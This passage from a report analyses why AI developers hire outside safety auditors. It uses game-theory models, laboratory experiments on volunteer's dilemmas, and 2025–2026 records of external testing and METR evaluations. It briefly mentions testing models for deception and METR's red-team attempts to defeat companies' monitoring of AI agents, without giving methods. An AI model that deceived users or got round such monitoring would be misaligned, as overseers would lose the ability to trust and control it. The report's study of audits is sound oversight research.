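Suppose the players are six outsiders, such as insurers, who can pay for an audit of one developer's model, but the developer consents only with probability *a*. If the outsiders know the developer's answer before they spend anything, they play the usual game when it agrees and can do nothing when it refuses. The chance of an audit is then *aP*, which is 33% when *a* = 0.5.

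The outsiders do worse if they have to commit money first, for instance to recruit specialists. An audit is then worth only *ab* to each of them on average, so

(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1) = *c*/(*ab*).

With *a* = 0.5, each outsider pays 4% of the time and at least one pays 23% of the time. The developer admits the auditor in half of those cases, so an audit takes place 12% of the time. If *a* is 0.4 or lower, no outsider pays.

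The audit rate can't exceed *a*, however much outsiders are willing to spend. The developer consents when its private gain outweighs the staff time, the exposure of secrets and the expected loss from bad findings, so outsiders might have to pay the developer as well as the auditor.

Another way to win consent is to make the report less informative. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen ask why certifiers that want to inform the public often give only rough grades. Many of these certifiers have no profit motive. Of 363 eco-label schemes, non-profits controlled 209, industry groups 59, governments 53 and for-profit companies 42. Harbaugh and Rasmusen suggest that certifiers often give rough grades because certification is voluntary and needs costly cooperation from the firm. An AI auditor might likewise have to choose between a vague report on a willing developer and no report at all.

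Some raters avoid this problem by using public information. Dranove and Jin contrast U.S. News & World Report, which can rank colleges without their participation, with the Leapfrog Group, which rates hospitals and needs data from them. Like the Leapfrog Group, frontier AI auditors need data from the companies they audit.

### Audits that cover only one company

Suppose a developer's own audit is still worth *b* to it, but a rival's audit is worth only *sb*, where *s* is a share between 0 and 1. A company that hires gets *b* − *c*. One that doesn't gets *sb* if anybody else hires, which averages *sb*[1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1)]. The two are equal when

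(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1) = 1 − (1 − *c*/*b*)/*s*.

With six companies and *c*/*b* = 0.4, the rates are as follows.

| Share *s* of the benefit from a rival's audit | Contribution rate *p* | Provision rate *P* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 24% | 81% |
| 0.7 | 32% | 90% |
| 0.61 | 56% | 99% |
| 0.6 or less | 100% | 100% |

The threshold is 1 − *c*/*b*, or 0.6, because a company can always get 0.6*b* by buying its own audit. If free-riding is worth no more than that even when a rival is certain to hire an auditor, the company has no reason to free-ride.

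The formula assumes that a second rival's audit adds nothing to the first. If audits of five rivals are more reassuring than an audit of one, companies will hire auditors less often than the table suggests.

This change can reverse the effect of group size. Weesie and Franzen note that their results on group size assume that costs and benefits stay the same as the group grows. But an audit of one company out of six probably does less for the industry's reputation than an audit of one out of two. If *s* fell from 1 to 0.6 as the industry grew from two companies to six, the contribution rate would rise from 60% to 100%, instead of falling to 17%.

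An audit of one developer's models provides little evidence about another's, so *s* is probably low for most purposes. If so, the theory predicts that every developer for which an audit is worth the price and the risk of bad findings will buy one. A developer that doesn't buy one probably judges that the price and the risk outweigh the benefit, rather than free-riding on its rivals.

### When one audit is not enough

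Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that individual contributions to a public good don't always add up. Only the largest contribution counts in a best-shot good, and only the smallest counts in a weakest-link good. In Varian's example, the safety of a city with several walls may depend on the highest one, but if the city has a single wall of uneven height, an attacker will go for the lowest point.

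The snowdrift game treats audits as a best-shot good. This is reasonable if the benefit is knowledge that everyone can use, such as a better way to test whether a model is deceiving its users. But if the benefit is protection from a dangerous model, safety depends on the least careful developer, and auditing five careful developers does nothing about a careless sixth.

Suppose the six companies each get *b* only if all six hire. No company wants to be the only one to hire, since it would pay *c* for nothing, or the only one to refuse. The two pure equilibria are therefore that all six hire and each nets 0.6*b*, or that none hires and each gets nothing.

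There is also a mixed equilibrium, which mirrors the one in the basic game. Each company hires 83% of the time, and all six hire in only 33% of rounds. This equilibrium is unstable because a company that expects slightly more hiring from its rivals does better by always hiring, and one that expects slightly less does better by never hiring. Audits are strategic complements here, so a public commitment from one company encourages the rest.

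In Varian's model, a best-shot good depends on the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, and a weakest-link good depends on the person with the lowest. He finds that adding people with different costs tends to make a weakest-link system less reliable, because one of them may find effort very costly. A new developer with little interest in audits would be harmless in the snowdrift game, but could make everyone else's audits pointless in a weakest-link game.

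Deciding in turn solves the weakest-link problem. If the sixth company sees that the first five have hired auditors, it will too, and since each company can foresee this, they all hire. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments in which players moved in turn. As theory predicts, they free rode least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods.

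### Deciding in turn

In the snowdrift game, if companies decide in a known order and can see earlier decisions, the last one to decide hires the auditor, whether there are two companies or six. With six, the contribution rate averages 17% across companies, but the provision rate is 100%.

The quality of the audit may suffer, though. In Varian's model, two players choose how much effort to make, and the second sees what the first has done. If the keener player goes first and the two are fairly similar, it can do nothing and leave the job to the other, who makes less effort than the keener player would have. Varian recommends that the less keen player go first to get the most reliable result. A developer that would have paid for a deep audit might similarly hold back and leave a rival to buy a shallow one.

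Frontier developers release models continually, so it is hard to say which company is last, but they can take turns over many rounds. Przepiorka, Bouman and de Kwaadsteniet (2020), in *The emergence of conventions in the repeated volunteer's dilemma*, describe taking turns as a convention that can emerge without discussion when players are equal. When one player has lower costs, the usual convention is for that player to volunteer every time. Both conventions produce one audit per round.

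### Waiting for someone else

A company that hasn't hired an auditor can still hire one later. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, points out that when players can see what the others do, the decision becomes how long to wait. Each player hopes somebody else will act first, but everyone loses something while they wait.

In a simple version of the game, six identical companies pay in full. The current generation of models lasts a year on average but could be replaced at any moment, and an audit is useful only until it is replaced. A company that waits a little longer risks losing *b* − *c* if the generation ends, but saves *c* if a rival hires first. In the symmetric equilibrium, the expected loss and saving are equal, so the other five companies must hire at a combined rate of (*b* − *c*)/*c*, or 1.5 per year. The rate for all six is then 1.8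 per year, compared with a replacement rate of 1 per year. An audit therefore arrives in time for 1.8/2.8, or 64%, of generations, and these audits come about four months after release on average.

That provision rate is almost the same as the 67% in the basic game, so provision rates alone could hardly distinguish the two models, but timing could. In the waiting game, audits come late, and duplicates never occur because the first audit ends the wait. When companies decide simultaneously, two or more hire an auditor in 27% of rounds.

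Companies probably don't know exactly what an audit would cost their rivals. *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) analyses this case. As Bilodeau and Slivinski summarise it, everyone values the public good equally, but each player's cost of providing it is known only to that player, and those with higher costs wait longer. The player with the lowest cost therefore provides the good, contrary to the mixed equilibrium's prediction. Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg describe delay as how players coordinate in such games, because waiting prevents several of them from doing the same work.

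The uncertainty may also change the effect of group size. Weesie finds that a larger group can be more likely to produce the good if players are uncertain enough about one another.

Delay isn't inevitable, however. Bilodeau and Slivinski assume that everyone's costs and benefits are common knowledge and that the benefits end at a known time. Each player therefore has a cut-off, after which too little time is left for the job to be worth its cost. Once the others have passed theirs, the player with the latest cut-off would have to do the job alone. The others can foresee this and will wait, so, reasoning backwards, that player may as well act at once and enjoy the benefit for longer.

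Other things being equal, this player has the highest ratio of benefit to cost, the most impatience or the longest time to enjoy the benefit. A developer that planned to keep selling its current model for years would be a natural candidate. If hiring an auditor is a waiting game of this kind, the same type of company should hire every time, and promptly.

### When silence is bad news

The theories described so far treat an audit as something a company would rather leave to its rivals. Economists who study disclosure assume instead that a company with good news wants people to hear it. Grossman and Milgrom each published the central argument in 1981.

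In Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman knows facts about a product and may hide them but can't misreport them. The buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. If the buyer assumes the worst about anything left out, the salesman does best to reveal everything. Milgrom proves that the salesman reveals everything in every equilibrium where the buyer responds sensibly to each possible report.

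Suppose six developers have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each knows its own score and could prove it with a free audit. If nobody hires an auditor, customers assume that each developer has the average score of 3.5. The developers with 4, 5 and 6 can do better by proving their scores, so they hire auditors. Customers then expect the silent developers to average 2, so the developer with 3 hires too. That lowers the average to 1.5, so the developer with 2 also hires. Only the developer with 1 has nothing to gain from an audit, and customers can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this unravelling.

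Unravelling makes audits complements, because each company that is audited lowers the average quality of those that remain unaudited. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim note the same effect of certification on goods without a certificate. A developer whose rivals have all hired auditors should therefore feel more pressure to hire one, which is the reverse of what the snowdrift game predicts.

The process stops early if audits are expensive. Dranove and Jin credit Grossman and Hart and, separately, Jovanovic with showing that only sellers above some quality threshold then disclose. In the example, suppose an audit costs the equivalent of 1.2 points of safety score. The developers with scores of 5 and 6 hire at once, and the one with 4 follows when the average of the silent group falls to 2.5. The average then falls to 2, and the developer with 3 stays silent because it would be left with only 1.8 after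 paying, so only the safest half of the companies hire auditors.

Milgrom's argument also assumes that the salesman already knows the facts, but an AI developer may need the audit to discover what its model can do. Customers then can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad result or never had its model audited. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, find that a profit-maximizing certifier creates this ambiguity, because only some sellers acquire information and the market gets partial disclosure. A regulator seeking the most transparency would choose a less precise test, which leads more sellers to get certified.

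Dranove and Jin list further reasons why companies stay silent, several of which could apply here. Buyers may not understand the report, or the standard for certification may be unclear. A company with a good result today may worry that people will expect it to publish the next one, which could be worse. Milgrom shows that if buyers can absorb only a few facts, a seller picks the most favourable ones. A short public summary would let a developer do the same.

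### Rewarding auditors for finding faults

Everything so far assumes that auditors do good work. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models what happens when auditors have to decide whether good work is worth the expense. Its 50 auditors and 50 AI companies gradually imitate their more successful peers. Good auditors can detect unsafe behaviour but lose 1 unit of profit, while poor auditors detect nothing and break even. The government can't tell them apart, but the companies can, and some behave safely only when they face a good auditor.

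A government might offer auditors a bounty for every unsafe company they catch. In Bova et al.'s example, the bounty is 1.2, good auditing costs 1, and a good auditor catches 60% of unsafe companies. Even when every company is unsafe, a good auditor earns an average of 0.72 in bounties and so loses 0.28. A larger bounty could make good auditing profitable for a while, but companies would learn to behave safely in front of good auditors, who would then earn no bounties and lose the full 1 unit. Auditors would stop doing good audits, and companies would be free to be unsafe again.

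Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back from those who miss unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2, a good auditor who deters a company from unsafe behaviour keeps the money and nets 0.2, while a poor auditor loses the payment and makes nothing. The scheme works only if the government can discover what auditors missed and companies respond to good auditing. If companies are unsafe regardless, a good auditor loses about 0.57 under the paper's payoffs, while a poor one breaks even. The benefits are also weaker when there are only about ten AI companies, which is closer to the number at the frontier.

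The model can't predict how often companies hire auditors, because hiring is compulsory in it. But it shows that every company could have an auditor while none of the auditors detected anything, so a high contribution rate doesn't necessarily mean that audits are working.

### The predictions side by side

The next table compares the models for six players. Except in the disclosure models, *c*/*b* is 0.4 and each player that hires an auditor pays the full cost. The contribution rates are averages across players.

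| Model | Contribution rate | Provision rate | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic mixed equilibrium | 17% | 67% | Hirers change at random, and some rounds have no audit |
| Private gain of 0.3*b* | 37% | 94% | As above, with more duplicate audits |
| Private gain above *c* | 100% | 100% | Everyone hires, whatever rivals do |
| Expected loss of 0.2*b* from bad findings | 10% | 46% | Most rounds have no audit |
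| Cost plus expected loss above *b* | 0% | 0% | Nobody hires |
| Outsiders pay, and the developer consents half the time | 8% of outsiders | 33% | Audits depend on consent more than on outside demand |
| Rival's audit worth 0.8*b* | 24% | 81% | Some free-riding |
| Rival's audit worth 0.6*b* or less | 100% | 100% | Every company buys its own audit |
| Weakest-link good, pure equilibria | 0% or 100% | 0% or 100% | All hire or none do |
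| Visible decisions in a fixed order | 17% | 100% | The last company always hires |
| Taking turns over many rounds | 17% | 100% | A regular rota |
| Waiting game, identical companies | 11% | 64% | At most one audit, often months after release |
| Waiting game, unequal companies and a known end | 17% | 100% | The company with most to gain relative to cost hires at once |
| Disclosure at no cost | 83–100% | 100% | Only the least safe company might not hire |
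| Disclosure at a cost of 1.2 points | 50% | 100% | The safest companies hire |
| Compulsory audits (Bova et al.) | 100% by assumption | 100% by assumption | The quality of auditors depends on how the government rewards them |

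## Laboratory experiments: do people contribute at the predicted rate?

If the record of AI audits doesn't fit the mixed equilibrium, either developers aren't in a snowdrift game or they are in one but don't behave as the equilibrium assumes. Laboratory experiments can test the second possibility separately, because the experimenter sets *b* and *c* and tells the players what they are. If players don't contribute at the predicted rate, the problem is probably the equilibrium rather than the choice of game.

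### The two drivers in Lausanne

In *Human cooperation in social dilemmas*, Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues (2007) had 96 students at the University of Lausanne play either the snowdrift game or the prisoner's dilemma. Each student played 12 rounds with the same anonymous partner and held up a card to show each choice. The students were told that the game might end after any round.

In the snowdrift game, *b* was 300 and the shared cost *c* was 200, so the mixed equilibrium predicts a contribution rate of 50%. The students contributed 48% of the time, and chance could easily explain the difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the theory predicts no cooperation in a single round, they cooperated 29% of the time.

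This result is consistent with the mixed equilibrium, but these payoffs make it hard to distinguish the equilibrium from other explanations. The average contribution rate would also be 50% if the two players in each pair took strict turns, or if one always shovelled and the other never did.

Kümmerli and colleagues think many of the students were reacting to their partners. They classified 29 of the 48 snowdrift players as using either "tit-for-tat" (copying the partner's last move) or "Pavlov" (repeating a choice that worked and changing one that didn't). However, the classification could rest on as few as two decisions, so someone choosing at random might easily have been classified as either.

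The prizes may also have affected the result. The students played for Monopoly money, and only the four highest scorers in each game won real money, between 10 and 40 Swiss francs. A player trying to finish in the top four out of 48 has more reason to take risks than one trying to get a good average.

### Groups of two to a hundred

Most of the other experiments use the volunteer's dilemma, in which every contributor pays the full cost. They also vary group size, so they can test whether contribution and provision rates both fall as groups grow.

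Diekmann ran several of the earliest experiments. Diekmann's 1993 paper, which contains the odd result about unequal players, also reports an experiment with 328 students from the University of Mannheim. Each student filled in a questionnaire about one version of the game and received between 5 and 15 German marks. Those who faced a game with equal players and a cost-benefit ratio of 0.5 contributed more often than the equilibrium predicts, as people had in three earlier experiments.

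Franzen (1995), in *Group Size and One-Shot Collective Action*, tested much larger groups. Each of the 203 participants had between 1 and 100 co-players, with about 25 participants for each of the eight group sizes. According to a summary by Kopányi-Peuker (2018) in *Yes, I'll do it*, they too contributed more than predicted, and the contribution rate didn't fall steadily as groups grew.

Kopányi-Peuker then ran a larger experiment of the same kind, with 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia. Each person made one decision, in a group of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. The benefit was €10, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8.

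Other researchers let people play many times so they could learn. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, ran 20 rounds with groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12. Healy and Pate (2018), in *Cost asymmetry and incomplete information in a volunteer's dilemma experiment*, had 144 students play 24 rounds in groups of two or six. The benefit was $1, and volunteering cost 20 or 60 cents.

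In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018) presented the dilemma as a theft. One player could steal 50 units from each of the others, and any victim could then pay to recover everyone's money. The 252 participants played in groups with two or five potential victims. In both this experiment and Healy and Pate's, players met new partners every round, so they couldn't develop an understanding with any particular person.

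The table covers players with equal costs. The predicted rates for Kopányi-Peuker and the predicted provision rates for Diekmann and for Kümmerli and colleagues are new calculations from the formula in the theory. An asterisk marks a provision rate calculated from the observed contribution rate, assuming players chose independently.

| Experiment | Group size | *c*/*b* | *p* predicted | *p* observed | *P* predicted | *P* observed |
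|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kümmerli and colleagues, shared cost | 2 | 0.67 | 50% | 48% | 75% | not reported |
| Diekmann | 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 61% | 75% | 85%* |
| Diekmann | 5 | 0.5 | 16% | 28% | 58% | 81%* |
| Przepiorka and Diekmann | 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 47% | 75% | 72%* |
| Przepiorka and Diekmann | 5 | 0.5 | 16% | 24% | 58% | 75%* |
| Healy and Pate | 2 | 0.2 | 80% | 51% | 96% | 76%* |
| Healy and Pate | 6 | 0.2 | 28% | 26% | 86% | 83%* |
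| Healy and Pate | 2 | 0.6 | 40% | 37% | 64% | 60%* |
| Healy and Pate | 6 | 0.6 | 10% | 21% | 46% | 75%* |
| Kopányi-Peuker | 3 | 0.5 | 29% | 31% | 65% | 67% |
| Kopányi-Peuker | 3 | 0.8 | 11% | 20% | 28% | 41% |
| Kopányi-Peuker | 15 | 0.5 | 5% | 20% | 52% | 100% |
| Kopányi-Peuker | 15 | 0.8 | 2% | 11% | 21% | 100% |
| Kopányi-Peuker | about 100 | 0.5 | 0.7% | 21% | 50% | 100% |
| Kopányi-Peuker | about 100 | 0.8 | 0.2% | 18% | 20% | 100% |

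The predicted contribution rate, *p*, is often close to the observed rate in groups of two or three but far too low in large groups. The only large overestimate is for pairs with a cost of 20 cents, who were predicted to contribute 80% of the time but did so only 51% of the time. People seem to respond to the incentives, but less strongly than the equilibrium predicts.

Contribution rates respond less than the mixed equilibrium predicts, particularly to changes in the cost of contributing. When Healy and Pate tripled the cost in groups of six, the predicted contribution rate fell from 28% to 10%, but the actual rate fell only from 26% to 21%. Kopányi-Peuker found a clear effect of cost in groups of three and none in larger groups.

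So working backwards from a hiring rate to a cost-benefit ratio is risky. For Healy and Pate's groups of six with a true ratio of 0.6, the formula would give about 0.31. For Kopányi-Peuker's group of 103, it would give less than one ten-billionth, when the true ratio was 0.5. The earlier valuation of a $1 million audit at nearly $8 billion has the same weakness. A hiring rate that implies an absurd ratio may mean only that the companies aren't playing the mixed equilibrium.

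The prediction that *p* falls with group size does better. In all four comparisons in the table, the contribution rate was about two fifths to a half lower in groups of five or six than in pairs. The rate seems to level off in larger groups. At a cost of €5, Kopányi-Peuker's participants volunteered 20% of the time in groups of 15, 23% in the group of 39 and 21% in the group of 103. A handful of frontier developers is within the range of group sizes where the prediction works.

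The provision rate, the share of groups with at least one volunteer, doesn't fall with group size as the theory predicts. In Przepiorka and Diekmann's experiment, it should have dropped from 75% to 58% as the number of victims rose from two to five, but it did not fall significantly. Goeree and colleagues found that larger groups were less likely to end up without a volunteer. All 16 of Kopányi-Peuker's groups with 15 or more members had at least one volunteer, although there was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) concludes that experiments support the predicted fall in individual contributions but typically not the fall in provision.

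This weakens the worry that new frontier developers would make it less likely that anyone hires an auditor. Each company might hire less often, but the experiments suggest that having more potential buyers would at least make up for that.

### Mistakes that help the group

Goeree and colleagues explain the pattern with a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better-paying options more often but sometimes choose worse ones. Players also take each other's errors into account, and a single number sets how common the errors are.

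A new calculation shows how errors change the prediction for large groups. Suppose *c*/*b* is 0.4 and people make enough errors that they are only about 1.65 times as likely to choose an option worth 0.1*b* more than the alternative. The contribution rate then falls from 56% in pairs to 27% in groups of six and 19% in groups of twelve, but the provision rate rises from 80% to 85% and then 92%. Without errors, the provision rate would fall from 84% to 67% and then 63%.

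The difference comes from people who contribute when they would do better not to. In the ordinary equilibrium, *p* falls towards zero as the group grows. With these errors, players contribute 12% of the time even when they are sure somebody else will, so a big enough group almost certainly includes a volunteer.

Some of these apparent errors may be deliberate choices. Goeree and colleagues attribute the noise to unobserved random effects, which could include motives missing from the payoff table. They also found that some people volunteered much more readily than others, and they fitted a second version of the model to allow for this. A board signing a $1 million contract presumably chooses less carelessly than a student with a dollar at stake, but the same mathematics applies if companies have reasons for hiring auditors that outsiders can't see.

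Kopányi-Peuker asked participants why they had or hadn't volunteered. Volunteers agreed most strongly that they had wanted to make sure of earning something, and slightly less strongly that they had wanted to make everybody better off. This fits the idea that cautious players prefer a guaranteed payoff. Those who didn't volunteer mostly said they had expected others to do it. Economics students volunteered less than others, so they might be a better guide to how companies behave, but even they didn't follow the predicted pattern across groups.

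Volunteering more often than the mixed equilibrium predicts also raised people's earnings. In groups of 15 with the €8 cost, total earnings were about 4.6 times the predicted amount, and only 4% below what the group would have earned with exactly one volunteer. Groups of three at the same cost earned about a third of what they would have earned with exactly one volunteer, because most of them had none.

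### When one player's costs are lower

The mixed equilibrium oddly predicts that the player with the lowest cost-benefit ratio contributes least. Experiments with pairs of players clearly contradict this. The predicted rates in the next table come from the equilibrium in which both players randomise, and those for Przepiorka and Diekmann are new calculations.

| Experiment with pairs | *c*/*b* of the two players | Lower-cost player, predicted | Lower-cost player, observed | Higher-cost player, predicted | Higher-cost player, observed |
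|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diekmann | 0.4 and 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Diekmann | 0.1 and 0.5 | 50% | 95% | 90% | 19% |
| Diekmann | 0.2 and 0.8 | 20% | 84% | 80% | 7% |
| Healy and Pate | 0.2 and 0.6 | 40% | 92% | 80% | 16% |
| Przepiorka and Diekmann | 0.5 and 0.7 | 30% | 88% | 50% | almost never |

These results are close to the pure equilibrium in which the player with the lower cost always acts. Players reached it without talking, and in the last two experiments they did so with a new partner every round. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2013) had already concluded from theft experiments that arbitrary differences between people can be enough for a group to leave punishment to one member.

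Przepiorka and Diekmann describe a field experiment by Cramer and colleagues that found something similar. People heard someone fall from a ladder. Trained nurses were as likely to help when another person was present as people were when alone, but students were less likely to help when someone else was there.

The results for larger groups are less clear. Diekmann also tested the five-player example from the theory, in which the equilibrium has the four higher-cost players contribute 20% of the time and the lower-cost player 1%. In the experiment, 56% of the higher-cost players and 30% of the lower-cost ones contributed. Both rates are higher than predicted, but the higher-cost players did contribute more often, as the mixed equilibrium predicts. Diekmann suspected that the 56% was a fluke, because contributions had never been so high in three earlier experiments with equal players. Each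 rate also comes from fewer than 30 people.

The later theft experiment supports that suspicion. In groups of five, the low-cost player acted 73% of the time across all 15 rounds and 84% of the time in the last five. Przepiorka and Diekmann suggest that people in larger groups take longer to notice that one of them has lower costs.

In some of Healy and Pate's groups of six, contributing cost three players 20 cents and the other three 60 cents. In one equilibrium, the high-cost players never contribute and the low-cost players each contribute 55% of the time. There is no equilibrium in which all six randomise. The observed rates were 7% for the high-cost players and 53% for the low-cost players, so the mixed equilibrium predicted behaviour very well here, but only among the low-cost players. If developers behaved like this, the relevant group size would be the number with a strong interest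 in an audit, perhaps two or three, and the rest would wait.

Developers are unlikely to know exactly what an audit would cost a rival. In half of their sessions, Healy and Pate told players only their own cost. Players contributed 46.5% of the time on average in those sessions, compared with 37.5% in the others. The groups were no better off, because more rounds had several volunteers who all paid. Low-cost players still made most of the contributions. In groups of six, they contributed 60% of the time, while high-cost players contributed 11% of the time.

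### Taking turns

In the experiments with new partners every round, a player who volunteered in one round could not get the others to volunteer in the next. Keeping the same group together makes that possible.

Przepiorka and colleagues put 192 people into fixed groups of three for 48 rounds and showed them after each round who had volunteered. The benefit was 80 cents and the usual cost was 50 cents. By a new calculation, each person would volunteer 21% of the time in the mixed equilibrium, and almost half of the rounds would have no volunteer. If group members took turns, each would volunteer 33% of the time and every round would have exactly one volunteer.

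Earlier experiments had already produced both conventions, with equals taking turns and unequal groups relying on the low-cost member. In *Take one for the team!*, Diekmann and Przepiorka found that the size of the difference matters, because some unequal groups also took turns when one player's advantage was small.

Przepiorka and colleagues expected rotas to be more common among people who care about others' payoffs, since a rota shares the cost fairly, but found them less common. They also found that making one player stand out, without lowering that player's costs, was not enough to make that player the regular contributor. An AI company that is merely the most prominent might therefore not become the industry's regular buyer of audits unless it also had more to gain or less to pay.

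Pairs behave much the same way. In the experiment in *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma*, each pair played together repeatedly. Turn-taking was the main pattern when the two players had equal costs. When costs were unequal, the player with the lower cost was more likely to volunteer.

People may not need to talk to start taking turns. Sibly, Tisdell and Evans (2015) ran three other repeated games with and without "cheap talk", meaning messages that are free to send and don't bind the sender. Turn-taking emerged either way. None of the three was a volunteer's dilemma, so the result is only suggestive evidence that developers could share out audits without a formal agreement.

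People can also coordinate by waiting to see whether someone else acts. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for any one member to make an investment that benefited them all. Someone invested in about 84% of groups, but in roughly two thirds of those cases only at the very last moment. In a similar game with groups of nine, however, Otsubo and Rapoport found that people volunteered earlier than theory predicted.

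### From students to companies

Frontier developers know one another, decide repeatedly, can negotiate and can often see what their rivals have done. The experiments closest to their situation are therefore those with fixed groups and visible choices, where the mixed equilibrium describes behaviour worst. If developers are in a snowdrift game, they seem more likely to take turns hiring auditors, or to have one developer regularly do it, than to hire at random.

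AI companies may not have had enough time to settle into this pattern, though. Przepiorka and Diekmann's groups of five took about ten rounds, or a few minutes in a laboratory, to leave the job mostly to the low-cost player. If each generation of models counts as one round of audits, ten rounds would take years, and both the companies and the costs would change in that time.

The stakes are also very different. The players were mostly students who risked a few euros of an experimenter's money, and they decided alone. A developer's decision to hire an auditor involves lawyers, engineers and a board, any of whom might object, and the developer could lose customers if the audit revealed something embarrassing. The experiments can't show how much these differences matter. They also can't show whether an audit of one company benefits the others, because the experimenters built the shared benefit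 into the game.

If the developers with the most to gain from audits hire most often, that is evidence against the mixed equilibrium but not against the snowdrift game, because the people with the most to gain in volunteer's dilemma experiments also usually contribute most often. If nearly every developer hires, that would be harder to reconcile with the game itself. Among equal players in groups of five or six who knew one another's costs, the highest contribution rate reported in any of these experiments was 28%. The rate reached 65% in Healy and Pate's groups of six when everyone had the low cost but knew only their own.

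## Release records: how often outside evaluators have checked frontier models

The evidence of when AI companies hire auditors comes from the safety documents developers publish with their models, developers' answers to surveys, and evaluators' lists of their own work. No official register records when auditors are hired.

The hiring rate depends heavily on what counts as hiring an auditor. The loosest definition includes any model that an outsider tested before release, even a government institute that no company hired. A stricter one includes only private evaluators that a developer engaged. The strictest includes only cases in which outsiders used non-public information to check the developer's own safety claims, and these cases come closest to audits. Probabilities and cost-benefit ratios without a named source are this report's own calculations.

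### Flagship models in 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) compares the safety practices of leading AI companies, using evidence up to 8 November 2025. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, looked for outside testing of one flagship model from each of eight developers. In July 2026, it did the same for newer models and added a ninth developer, Mistral.

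| Developer | Flagship in 2025 | Outside testers before release | Flagship in 2026 | Outside testers before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Nine named | GPT-5.5 | Five named, plus others |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Some, not named | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
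| Meta | Llama 4 | None mentioned | Muse Spark | Eight named |
| xAI | Grok 4 | Some, not named | Grok 4.1 | None specified |
| DeepSeek | R1 | None mentioned | V4 | None mentioned |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | GLM-5 | None, according to Z.ai |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | None mentioned | Qwen 3.5 Max | None mentioned |
| Mistral | Not in the index | – | Mistral Large 3 | None mentioned |

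The records show outside tests of five of the eight flagships in 2025 (63%) and four of the nine in 2026 (44%), but much of this evidence comes from the companies. The only source for the tests of Grok 4 is xAI's answer to a Future of Life Institute survey, and that answer didn't name the testers. For Grok 4.1, the institute found no outside tests specified in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. xAI may have stopped commissioning tests or only stopped reporting them.

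If only named testers count, the rate rose from three of eight (38%) to four of nine (44%). So even the direction of the trend depends on whether one believes companies that report outside testing without naming the tester.

If government bodies are left out, three or four of the eight developers used a private evaluator in 2025, depending on who tested Grok 4, and three of the nine did in 2026. The academy that tested Z.ai's model belongs to China's industry ministry, and the UK institute was the only named tester of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic is not in the 2026 count, even though METR had reviewed two of its risk reports that spring, because the index covers only one model per company.

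In 2026, the institute also asked whether developers had commissioned independent experts to verify the developers' tests for dangerous capabilities and their interpretation of the results. It found no mention of this for any of the nine flagships. So the rate for roughly the same companies in the same year is 44%, 33% or zero, depending on the definition.

"Before release" also means before the public gets the model, which can be long after the company's staff start using it. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 only after it had deployed the models widely inside the company.

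### What METR has examined

METR's list of its model evaluations has 15 entries from March 2023 to September 2026. Developers cooperated in 12 of these evaluations, all of models from OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, which METR tested without the developers' involvement.

The list omits Claude Mythos 5, which METR (2026) tested before its release in June, and Claude Mythos 5.1, on which METR (2026) reported in September. It also omits METR's reviews of companies' own risk reports, which are more like audits than most model tests are. The next table therefore combines several METR pages, including the dated list in METR's *Updates*, and covers late October 2025 to early November 2026.

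| Published METR work | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of single models before release | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviews of the company's own risk reports or methods | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attempts to defeat the company's monitoring of its AI agents | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other assessments or investigations of one company | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint *Frontier Risk Report* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

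The joint report is the best evidence of how many companies will open their records to the same outsider in the same period. Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes periodic assessments of whole companies as much more promising for judging misalignment risk than tests of single models at release.

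If the nine companies in the 2026 index are the potential participants, the four named participants are again 44% of the total. They are the same four companies whose flagship models had outside testers that year. However, METR let participants leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information, so the published list includes only companies that stayed to the end, and others may have started.

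The items in the table also represent different amounts of checking. For Mythos 5, METR ran 38 difficult software tasks through an ordinary API and received a little additional information. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a staff member.

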